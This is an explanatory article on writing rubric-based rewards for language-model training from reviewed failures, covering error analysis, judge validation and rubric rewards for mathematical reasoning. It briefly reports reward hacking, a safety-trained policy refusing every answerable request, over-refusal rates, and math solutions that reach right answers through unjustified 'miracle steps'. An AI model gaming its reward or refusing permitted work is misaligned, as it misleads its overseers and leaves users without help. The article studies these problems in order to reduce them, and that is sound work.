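# Building Rubric Questions for Reward Design from Reviewed Model Failures

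## What a rubric-based reward is and why failures are used to write it

A rubric-based reward is a score used to train a language model, calculated from a weighted list of yes-or-no questions about what an answer should or should not contain. The list is called a rubric, and each question is a rubric item. A second language model reads the answer and evaluates each item, a program adds up the weights, and training pushes the first model towards answers with higher totals. Developers turned to these scores because many requests to language models, such as those for advice about a sore neck or help with a refund dispute, have no answer key. Rubric items can come from an author's idea of a good answer, or from reviewing the model's actual answers and writing a question for each recurring error.

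### Training from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs, without showing it correct answers. The model in training, called the policy, writes several outputs, called rollouts, for one prompt. A program or another model scores each rollout, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs a little more likely and low-scoring ones a little less likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus β × KL, where KL measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Even with this penalty, the policy can still raise its score without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

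A short program can score a solution to a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the known one, and it can score code by running tests. For open-ended requests, the usual choice has been a learned preference reward model. A reward model is any model whose score serves as the reward. To build a preference reward model, people rank replies to the same prompt, and a model learns to predict their rankings. It then gives any reply a single number, without reasons. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases from OpenAI where this mattered. In the first, some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm preferred those with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to a person in another country. The preference labels recorded only that these replies ranked higher. In the second, a policy trained on human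 safety rankings refused every request in the evaluation set that it should have answered. The team eventually traced this to ranking data with too few low-ranked refusals, a cause that the reward itself did not reveal.

A judge is a language model that grades outputs. In rubric-based training it usually receives the prompt, a reply and one item, and answers yes or no. Mu and colleagues observed that models classify more accurately when the task is specific, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they must rate a reply against a long policy. Accuracy on such specific statements also rose with model size, from 44% for their smallest grader to 94% for their largest. Medical items are harder, partly because doctors disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested against 60,896 physician labels, reached an agreement score (balanced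 F1) of 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. At that level, many single verdicts remain open to dispute. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), judge calls take up most of the running time of each training step, so a strong model writes the rubric once and a cheaper one does the grading.

Physicians wrote the grading criteria, or rubric items, for the 5,000 clinical conversations in the HealthBench benchmark. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints some of the items for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A reply gets +9 for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and +6 for advice to text less and call more. It gets −5 if it "does not advise on seeking professional help" for worsening headaches, tingling or weakness. The judge answers yes to the −5 item when that advice is missing, so a yes lowers the score. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic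 Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call such items atomic because the grader decides only whether something is present, not how much of it there is.

### From yes and no to a reward

A common way to combine the verdicts, which Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use in training and HealthBench uses in evaluation, is this:

r = (sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of the positive weights)

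An assistant that answers refund questions for a shop might be scored on three rubric items: "cites the policy in force on the order date" (+5), "states the deadline" (+3) and "promises a refund the policy does not allow" (−4). Suppose a reply cites the right policy, omits the deadline and promises a refund the policy does not allow. It earns (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 0.125. If it had only cited the policy, it would have earned 5 / 8 = 0.625. A reply that only promised the refund would earn −4 / 8 = −0.5.

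Many training runs do not use r as it stands. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that Rezaei and colleagues use, the policy writes a group of replies to one prompt, and what counts is how each reply compares with the others. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) works with groups of eight. Four are enough to see the effect:

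| Reply | Cites policy (+5) | States deadline (+3) | Promises forbidden refund (−4) | Reward | Relative to group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 1.000 | +1.4 |
| B | yes | no | no | 0.625 | +0.2 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | 0.500 | −0.2 |
| D | yes | no | yes | 0.125 | −1.4 |

The mean is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.3125. If the policy item is removed from the rubric, the positive weights sum to 3 and the rewards become 1, 0, −0.33 and −1.33, but the relative scores are still +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The policy item carried five of the eight available points, yet the model would have learned the same without it because every reply passed. An item that every reply fails also has no effect on the relative scores. Either kind of item affects them again once the replies differ on it, and an item that all four pass may still be worth keeping for evaluation. *RuACT*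 (2026) includes, as a comparison method, a rule that leaves an item's weight unchanged when the replies all get the same result on it and raises the weight by half when they split evenly.

The details of the formula vary, sometimes with little effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version that also gives a reply credit for avoiding a penalised behaviour and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The reply that scored 0.125 would then score 5/12, or about 0.42. But the change only shifts and rescales the rewards for a given prompt, so the last column of the table would stay the same.

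### Rules written in advance

Researchers broke good behaviour into separate rules before anyone spoke of rubrics as rewards. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow with 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Human raters received one rule at a time, tried to talk the agent into breaking it, and recorded whether it had. The team trained a model on these records to predict violations and used its output as part of the reward. The finished agent broke the rules 8% of the time when raters tried to make it do so, though training did not help with several rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice. Because the untrained agent rarely produced harmful text unless provoked, the team took candidate failures from the existing literature,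 wrote the rules on harm, and then looked for cases where the agent broke them.

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards method uses a language model in place of human raters. Mu and colleagues started from a written policy on what the model should refuse and how. From it they wrote short statements about a reply, such as "Response contains a short apology", and had a grader model estimate the probability that each was true. They added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. They needed only 518 hand-labelled replies, which they used to tune the grader's instructions. In the researchers' own blind rating, the model trained on human safety rankings gave no unsafe replies but refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. The model trained with rules gave safe replies 97% of the time and refused 3% of the requests it should have answered.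 On F1, a measure that balances safety against over-refusal, the model trained with rules scored 97.1 and the one trained on human rankings 91.7. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since it launched GPT-4, but the method is hard to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay.

Safety policies are fairly uniform across prompts, but a question in medicine or chemistry needs its own criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI therefore gave every prompt its own rubric. They had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, giving the models a reference answer for each. The average rubric had 7.5 items, each labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote 16 replies to each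 prompt for GPT-4o-mini to judge.

Gunjal and colleagues tried three ways of scoring with a rubric. In the explicit variant, the judge graded each item separately and a program took the weighted sum. The pitfall items had positive wording ("avoids misinformation"), so the program could divide by the total of all the weights. In the implicit variant, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The predefined variant applied the same four general criteria, such as being concise, to every prompt. In the comparison methods, the judge had no rubric and rated the reply from 1 to 10, with or without the reference answer.

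The implicit variant did best, with relative gains over the plain rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The predefined list did poorly, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to general criteria missing a prompt's specific requirements and common mistakes. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts, models trained with the plain rating scored 23.9%, and those trained with the rating against a reference answer scored 31.7%. Training with model-written rubrics gave 35.9% when the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not, while training with human-written rubrics gave 34.8%.

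Part of the 31% gain may come from the policy adjusting to one judge's habits, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but much harder to explain that way. The evidence supports giving the judge specific criteria. There is little support for fixed weights, since the best variant did not use the weighted sum, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle, though easier to interpret.

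Training on answers that can be checked is a special case of training on rubrics. If a rubric has a single item of weight 1, "the final answer matches the known answer", the reward is 1 when the answer matches and 0 when it doesn't. A program that checks mathematics answers would give the same reward.

### Why the items should come from failures

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues removed every pitfall item from the rubrics, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. A language model had written those pitfalls after seeing the question and a good answer, but none of the policy's attempts. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good pitfall items require someone to anticipate the model's most common or critical failures, which is difficult without seeing its attempts. This is a conjecture, because they did not test pitfalls based on errors the policy had actually made.

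Rezaei and colleagues give an example of how a rubric written from an imagined good answer can fall short. The prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards +9 for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two replies mention this, but one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unrequested remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks. If every reply in a group mentions the limewater, the relative scores are all zero, and the policy learns nothing about the difference. The rubric's author correctly listed what a good answer contains, but the list didn't cover the policy's actual fault, which was adding information nobody asked for.

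The remedy is to read the outputs before writing the items, and to go on reading them. As a loop, it has five steps.

1. Collect traces. A trace is the stored record of what a model produced on one task, with any reasoning and tool calls. It may come from a product's logs, from training runs or from a public collection. The best-known collection is WildChat, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gathered 1 million ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to share them. Stored conversations need checking before anyone draws conclusions from them: a later release, WildChat-4.8M, contains such large spikes of apparently automated traffic that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards.

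2. Review them. Reviewers note what went wrong in each trace and group the notes into failure modes, meaning kinds of error that recur and fit into one sentence. The whole activity goes by the name of error analysis.

3. Write an item for each failure mode that matters. The refund rubric shows the difference this makes to the wording. Someone who had never seen the assistant at work would probably write "cites the refund policy". The words "in force on the order date" are what a reviewer adds after watching it quote today's terms to a customer who bought under the old ones.

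4. Score and train. The judge applies the items to new rollouts, the program computes r, and the algorithm updates the policy. Before any training, the same items can serve to measure how common each failure is.

5. Collect again. A trained policy makes different mistakes. Some old items no longer separate one reply from another, and the policy may have found ways to satisfy an item's wording without its purpose.

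Chen and colleagues call rubrics distilled from past failures "error-inductive". Shan and Shao describe a related workflow for systems that revise their own criteria, in which developers start with an initial set, evaluate the policy, refine the rubric or the judge, and train further. They warn that once the rubric and the policy shape each other, errors can feed back into both, and the outcome depends heavily on the evaluator. People who read the traces themselves have some protection against this, but the reading takes time.

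## Reading stored outputs by hand: error analysis in product teams

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers to review what language models produce. Their course is about products built on an existing model, such as a support assistant, so the grading questions it covers are usually used to test a product rather than train a model. Both uses require the same preparation, because somebody has to find out what goes wrong and write a question about it that a grader can answer yes or no. In *AI Evals*, a long collection of questions from the course, Husain and Shankar say that error analysis and evaluation take up 60–80% of development time on their own projects.

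### From notes to questions

In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend starting with about 100 varied traces, generated from made-up inputs if the product has no users yet. A reviewer who knows the subject reads each trace and writes a free-form note on what went wrong. Beginners should note only the first failure in each trace, because an early error often causes the later ones. For example, if the refund assistant from the previous section looks up the wrong order, it will also get the deadline and the amount wrong, and noting all three errors would count one fault three times.

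Reviewers describe problems as the user experiences them and leave causes for later. *AI Evals* describes a support agent that tells a customer an order has shipped but provides no tracking link. The reviewer should note this even if the agent cannot fetch the link. The problem may need an engineer's fix rather than a rubric item, but the team still has to know about it. Husain and Shankar find that reviewers who put off looking for causes write better notes and get through more traces.

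Next, the reviewer groups similar notes into failure modes. The note-taking and grouping steps come from qualitative social research, where they are called open coding and axial coding. skills.sh's *error-analysis*, a set of instructions for a coding agent that guides a reviewer through the process, adds a second pass in which every trace gets a label for each failure mode. This makes the counts more accurate, because notes on only the first failure in each trace undercount errors that tend to come late in a conversation.

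Reading continues until new traces neither add a failure mode nor change an existing one, a point that researchers call theoretical saturation. The team fixes the plain bugs and writes pass/fail questions for the frequent failures that remain. A program can answer some of them, such as whether a tool call used the right arguments. A judge answers those that take judgement, and its instructions can include labelled examples. An invented result for the refund assistant might look like this:

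| Failure mode | Traces out of 100 | Question | Passing reply | Failing reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies today's terms to an older order | 10 | Does the reply use the refund terms in force on the order date? | "You ordered in March, so you have 60 days." | "Refunds close after 30 days," about the same order |
| Announces a refund too early | 6 | Does the reply wait for the payment tool to confirm before it says the refund went through? | "I've requested the refund and it is still pending." | "Your refund is on its way," after a failed tool call |
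| Gives no tracking link | 5 | None, because the assistant has no access to tracking | | |

The list goes out of date as the product changes. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh traces after any major change. Teams typically repeat the review every two to four weeks, and in between they read 10 to 20 unusual traces a week.

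### What a hundred traces can show

A student's notes on the course, *Standout Ideas from Lesson 2 of the AI Evals Course* (2025), record that 10 to 15 traces are too few and that 100 is a rough guide. Simple probability supports this. If a failure occurs in 2% of traces and the reviewer draws traces at random, the chance of seeing it at least once in n traces is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 26% for 15 traces, 45% for 30 and 87% for 100.

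A product usually has more than one rare failure. If ten failures occur independently, each in 2% of traces, the chance that all ten appear among 100 traces is 0.867¹⁰, or about 24%. The reviewer's list will probably lack at least one of them.

A failure that never appears in 100 random traces may still be fairly common. If it occurs in 3% of traces, a sample of 100 would miss it about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so finding none rules out only rates above roughly 3% at 95% confidence. Saturation gives even less assurance when the final stretch of reading is short. If 20 more random traces reveal no new failure modes, the modes still missing from the list could together affect up to 14% of traces at the same confidence level.

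The counts are rough too. Ten failures in 100 traces are compatible with a true rate from 5% to 18%, and six with a rate from 2% to 13%, so the first two rows of the table could easily be in the wrong order.

Reading random traces is a slow way to find rare errors. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) lists quicker ones. A team can cluster traces by content and read a few from each cluster, look at extremes such as very long conversations, start from users' complaints, or have a model flag likely failures. Each method misses some errors, since users don't report everything and a model tends to flag familiar kinds of failure. Husain and Shankar therefore advise keeping some random traces in every batch. The team can also use these to estimate how often an error occurs across all traffic, because a batch full of complaints is a poor basis for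 that estimate.

### Why a person writes the first notes

Husain and Shankar advise against starting with a taxonomy proposed by a language model, even though a model could read all 100 traces in minutes. They base this mostly on what they have seen in class. In *How to Master AI Evals*, an interview with both of them, Shankar describes demonstrations in which they paste a trace into ChatGPT and ask whether the assistant was correct. ChatGPT says yes and misses the errors. Bakshi (2025), in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, reports a lesson in which ChatGPT proposed categories for a set of notes and left out "Did not invoke tool". He concludes that a person should sort the notes into the model's categories by hand to check whether the categories fit.

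These are anecdotes about 2025 models, and a current model might well notice a missing tool call. Two other reasons depend less on the model's ability. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, warn that early suggestions can bias the reviewer into overlooking failures that depend on knowledge of the product. The trace may also lack that knowledge. For example, a polite, fluent refund reply doesn't show that the shop changed its terms in April. A model given the policy's history could catch the error, but someone would first have to realise that the history matters.

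The advice has loosened as coding agents have improved. Husain and Shankar now ask reviewers to read 30 traces by hand, rather than all 100 in order. An agent then searches the rest of the pool for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes Shankar's error-discovery tool, which automates much of the work around reading outputs. The tool is a "skill", a file of written instructions that a coding agent follows. According to skills.sh's *error-discovery*, the agent first studies the data, then builds a page for reviewing it and selects a varied sample. After each note the reviewer writes, the agent updates the failure taxonomy and checks earlier traces for any new pattern. It also uses the notes to choose whether to show a similar case or a different kind of failure next, a technique known as active learning.

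The person still decides what counts as a failure, and the instructions restrict the tool to interactive sessions. But the agent chooses most of the traces that the person sees. If it never selects traces with a certain kind of failure, that failure stays off the list, just as it would if the agent had written the list alone. The random traces in each batch are the main protection against this.

### Criteria drift

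Shankar had already found a different problem with criteria written in advance: people change their minds as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a prompt's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, and the developer edits them. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions to a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that agrees best with those marks.

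The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes its criteria without human input. Two of them graded all the outputs for two tasks. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, while both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. For extracts from doctor–patient calls, both systems caught 33% of the bad outputs, EvalGen with three checks and SPADE with five. Human editing shortened the list of checks for both tasks and improved it for one. Either system's checks would make a poor reward, since both missed two thirds of the bad outputs on the medical task.

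The team then watched nine practitioners, recruited through Twitter, use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. All nine had built language-model products. The supplied task was to extract up to three well-known people or organisations from each of 100 tweets. Seven participants started with criteria, most of them using GPT-4's, and the other two graded some outputs first.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, but EvalGen let them do so only by finishing the process and restarting it. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs copied "#Nike" from a tweet while others wrote "Nike", and became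 unsure what the rule about hashtags was for. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues use the term criteria drift for this pattern, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

The study partly supports both sides of the argument about model-written lists. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block. But one of the two who graded outputs first found rules that could not have come from the prompt. Another participant, who had started from the suggestions, thought the tool should make everyone read at least 20 outputs first. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine gave scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

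Because of criteria drift, a rubric written in advance will lack items for failures that nobody has seen yet. Earlier labels also go stale. If a reviewer relaxes "all" to "most" halfway through, the first half of the labels follow a stricter rule than the second, and a judge that applies either rule perfectly will seem to make mistakes. The reviewer then has to regrade the earlier outputs, as several participants did.

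Shankar and colleagues add that any change to the prompt or the model can shift the criteria again, and they doubt that the criteria ever settle. They did not study training, but the point applies even more strongly there because the purpose of training is to change the model.

Some drift is also a lowering of standards. The reviewers who settled for "most" may have recognised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have got used to what the model did. If they had got used to it, the relaxed item would give a flattering score in a product test, and in a reward it would stop pushing the policy to improve. A written reason for each change would help a team tell which had happened.

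This evidence is limited to nine people doing one short task. The task didn't come from their own work, so some of the drift may have come from working out what it required. But the paper also cites earlier research showing that teachers often revise their marking schemes as they see more students' work, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to EvalGen.

### From comments to metrics: AutoLibra

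*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) also starts from human reading but uses a model to do the grouping. It applies to agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as finding a product on a website. People watch what an agent did and leave an ordinary comment, which takes less than five minutes per trace.

GPT-4o splits each comment into points and ties each point to the behaviour it refers to, with a plus or minus sign. For example, it ties "The agent did not choose iPhone 14/15" to the moment when the agent picked "iPhone 16 Pro" from a menu. o3-mini then clusters the points into metrics, each with a definition, a list of good behaviours and a list of bad ones. A judge rates every trace on every metric as +1, −1 or not applicable.

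Zhu and colleagues evaluate a set of metrics by its coverage and redundancy. Coverage is the share of points in the human comments that match a rating of the same sign from the judge. Redundancy is the share of the judge's ratings that match nothing in the comments. The program generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics, keeps those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and picks the one with the least redundancy. It then repeats the search around that size until the figures stop changing.

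Redundancy is the less convincing measure because each trace came with only one comment, so a judge that correctly flags something the commenter didn't mention makes the redundancy figure worse.

Coverage levelled off at six to ten metrics. It reached 88% on two sets of web tasks but only 60% on Sotopia, a set of simulated social conversations. Coverage fell by less than five points on comments the program had not used to build the metrics. When the team removed the good and bad examples, leaving only the definitions, coverage dropped by up to 30%. This drop is the best evidence in this section for giving each question a passing and a failing example.

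For each of five datasets, people checked 40 cases of every step except clustering. They fully agreed with 95% of the links between comments and behaviour, 92% of the judge's ratings and 90% of the matches used for coverage. They did not check the clustering, which Husain and Shankar consider the most important step, because sorting more than 400 points by hand would have taken too long.

Comparing AutoLibra's categories with ones written by experts gives an indirect check. For the web agent tested on the WebVoyager benchmark, the experts had put 44% of failures under "navigation stuck". AutoLibra split that category into four that are much easier to turn into yes-or-no questions, including poor recovery from errors and redundant steps. But AutoLibra, which worked only from text, missed the category for the agent misreading what was on the screen, to which the experts had attributed 25% of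 failures.

The metrics helped improve agents. Two of the researchers rewrote an agent's prompt for the puzzle game Baba-Is-AI over three rounds. In each round they read 18 new traces and looked only at the metrics, not at whether the agent won. The win rate rose from 33.3% to 52.7% according to the paper's results table, though its text gives 25% and 55%.

In a second experiment, the team trained a web agent on its own best traces, choosing the top 10% by total score on the metrics. Success on WebVoyager rose from 34.8% to 39.7% over three rounds. Choosing traces by a judge's verdict on whether the agent had finished the task brought no significant gain. Training on selected traces is simpler than reinforcement learning, and the gain was modest. Still, the experiment shows that selecting traces with questions drawn from people's comments can improve an outcome the questions don't directly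 measure. Five of the researchers wrote the comments for all but one dataset, so the method has had little testing with ordinary users.

### Checking the judge against human labels

After writing a question, the team has to check whether a judge answers it as the reviewer would. Husain and Shankar ask for 100 to 200 labelled traces per failure mode. The team may use 10% to 20% of these as examples in the judge's instructions. It splits the rest equally into a set for refining those instructions and a test set that it uses once, at the end.

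The share of traces on which judge and reviewer agree is a poor measure of how well the judge detects failures. If 10% of traces contain a failure, a judge that passes everything agrees with the reviewer 90% of the time and catches none of the failures. Judges that pass nearly everything are common in practice. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on 366 buggy Python programs. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, most of the models almost always approved the feedback, whether or not it was correct.

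Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately avoids the problem. Sensitivity is the share of traces with a given failure that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of traces without it that the judge leaves unflagged. skills.sh's *validate-evaluator*, the part of Husain and Shankar's toolkit that covers this step, tells the team to refine the judge until both exceed 90%. Drupal's *Trusting your judges*, documentation for an evaluation tool from outside their group, has adopted the same threshold.

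A judge that clears it still gives a distorted failure rate. If the true rate is θ, the judge flags a share p of all traces, made up of real failures it catches and sound traces it flags by mistake:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

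If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 14% of traces, the implied true rate is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.85, or 10.6%.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. In their simulations of a less accurate judge, the usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, while theirs did about 95% of the time. The corrected interval can be wide. Suppose the figures of 0.90 and 0.95 come from 40 failing and 40 sound traces, a normal size for Husain and Shankar's test set, and the judge has flagged 140 of 1,000 new traces. Their formula then gives an interval of 0 to 17% for the true failure rate.

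Nearly all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about specificity. Most traces are sound, so a small error in the estimated false alarm rate greatly changes the total. Using 400 sound traces instead of 40 narrows the interval to 7–15%. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labelling effort, which in this example gives about four sound traces for every failing one. Husain and Shankar recommend roughly equal numbers, which is sensible for learning how a judge goes wrong but inefficient for measuring a rare failure.

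The correction works even if failures are much more common in the labelled set than in real traffic, but it assumes the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. That may not hold if, for example, real replies are longer than the labelled ones and length affects the judge.

The formula also corrects only the overall rate. Of the 140 flags, about 95 are real and 45 are false, and the formula doesn't identify which are false. A team tracking its failure rate doesn't need that information, but in training every flagged rollout loses reward, so almost a third of the penalties would fall on replies without the fault. The share of false flags grows as training makes the fault rarer. If the true rate fell to 2%, the same judge would still flag 6.7% of replies, and nearly three quarters of those flags would be false. A judge good enough to find a common failure may therefore be too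 inaccurate to remove the remaining cases through training.

### One reviewer or several

All of these figures depend on the reviewer's labels being correct, but reviewers disagree. In the EvalGen study, two participants wrote what looked like the same rule against hashtags. One wanted the tool to ignore "#Nike", and the other wanted "Nike" in the output without the symbol. Both got the same code, which checked for the "#" character and matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

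Husain recommends appointing one person to write the notes. On Lenny's Podcast (2025), he said that many teams get bogged down by having a committee do it, and that the expense can stop the work altogether. He would choose a subject expert whose taste the team trusts, often the product manager. He and Shankar call this person a "benevolent dictator".

Besides costing less, a single reviewer may apply one rule throughout, although the EvalGen study shows people drifting away from their own rules. If the two EvalGen participants had each labelled half of the traces, the labels would have followed two different rules, and no judge could have matched them all. When several people grade, Shankar and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from crowdsourcing, such as majority votes or a model of each grader's accuracy. These help when graders make careless mistakes, but they do not resolve disagreements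 about what a rule is for, such as the one about hashtags.

With only one reviewer, nobody finds out what that reviewer misses or merely prefers. A second expert who labels the same 100 traces would reveal this with modest extra work, provided the team checks more than raw agreement. Suppose each expert marks 10 traces as failures, and only five of those are the same. Each expert then accepts half of the traces the other failed, yet they agree on 90 of the 100. Two people who each failed 10% of traces at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

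When two experts disagree about a shop's refund assistant, they can discuss it and let one of them decide, since the shop is entitled to its own standard. But if the question will be used as a reward, the traces they disagree on are a reason to rewrite it before training. Otherwise, a judge that matched the first expert perfectly would penalise the policy for replies that the second expert considers fine.

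## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning: the Rubric Reward Model for mathematics

Final answers in mathematics are easier to grade consistently than refund replies because a program can compare them, but an unsound solution can still reach the right answer. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, reviewed solutions from a small model that they had trained only on final answers. They sorted the unsound solutions into six failure modes, then built a Rubric Reward Model that grades the whole solution.

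In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a point goes through six rounds of the same three operations: reflect in the x-axis, move up 2 units, reflect in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. Undoing one round means reversing all three operations, but the model counted each reversed operation as a whole round. It stopped after six reversed operations, having undone only two rounds, and gave the result, (−7, −1), as the starting point. The answer is correct because two rounds always return a point to where it was, but the solution omits this fact. A reward based on the answer alone still gives the solution full marks. Yuan and colleagues call such a solution a false positive.

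### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A process reward scores the intermediate steps and adds up the scores:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r_t is the score for step t, given the problem and everything written up to that point. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a checker exists, but they don't show which step caused success or failure. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to hack if badly specified.

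In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the steps of a solution differ in correctness from its final answer. They had a judge grade every step of about 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Of the 388 solutions with a correct answer, half contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of their steps were wrong. In the solutions with an incorrect answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. An outcome reward gives every step in a solution the same credit, so it rewards wrong steps when the final answer is correct and penalises right steps when it is incorrect.

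*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends outcome feedback when a low rate of wrong final answers is enough, because it needs fewer labels. It recommends process feedback when the steps must also be correct, which may be the case in education.

Training on answers can still improve reasoning, since a sound solution is more likely to end correctly than an unsound one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues for this effect. It also reports, from manual inspection, that a base model frequently reached correct answers through flawed reasoning before any such training. Yuan and colleagues compare two trained models, so their comparison does not show whether training on answers made false positives more common or only failed to remove them.

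### Six failure modes

The review covered 680 solutions, four attempts at each of 170 competition mathematics problems from AIME2024, AMC2023, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with an outcome reward, wrote the solutions. Gemini-2.5-Pro first compared each one with a reference solution, listed the errors and explained how the answer could still be right. It then condensed these reports into a draft taxonomy.

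Four PhD students with substantial training in advanced mathematics checked the solutions by hand, deciding whether each was a false positive and assigning it to a category in the draft taxonomy, or to "Other" with an explanation. They could use search engines and language models, and they discarded anything beyond their expertise. The team then used the "Other" cases to revise the taxonomy. Husain and Shankar recommend the reverse order for hand review, with people writing the first notes. The students could choose "Other" when no draft category fit, but they still had to recognize when that was the case.

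The counts and examples in the table come from Yuan and colleagues. The questions are invented to show how each failure mode might look as a rubric item.

| Failure mode | Count | Example | Possible rubric item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0, and the solution happens to be x = 2 | Does the solution rule out x = 0 before dividing? |
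| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | Does every simplification follow a valid rule? |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and declares n² + n even for all n | Does the solution prove the claim for every n? |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writes x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no justification | Does the value of x follow from earlier lines? |
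| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | Does the solution prove that the largest triangle is equilateral? |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | Is the value of x correct? |

A single solution can show several of these failures. In one, the model had to find two functions. After two failed attempts, it wrote f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without deriving them, which is a miracle step. It then checked only n = 1 and declared the result true for all n. Finally, it evaluated f²(n), which here means f(f(n)), as n² instead of n, though this error did not affect the answer.

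The failure modes also differ greatly in seriousness. A student might lose one mark for the most common type, a missing check that x is not zero. Writing down an unsupported answer is more serious, and Yuan and colleagues investigated where those answers come from.

### Whether the model remembers the answers

They suspect that the model has seen some of the problems and their answers before, and that it recalls the answer but cannot reconstruct the argument. To test this, they made the outcome-trained model give a final answer with no working. They collected its 64 most likely answers using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations as the model writes, and checked whether the correct answer was among them. It was for 33% to 73% of the samples, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for the miracle-step cases and 63% for the other false positives.

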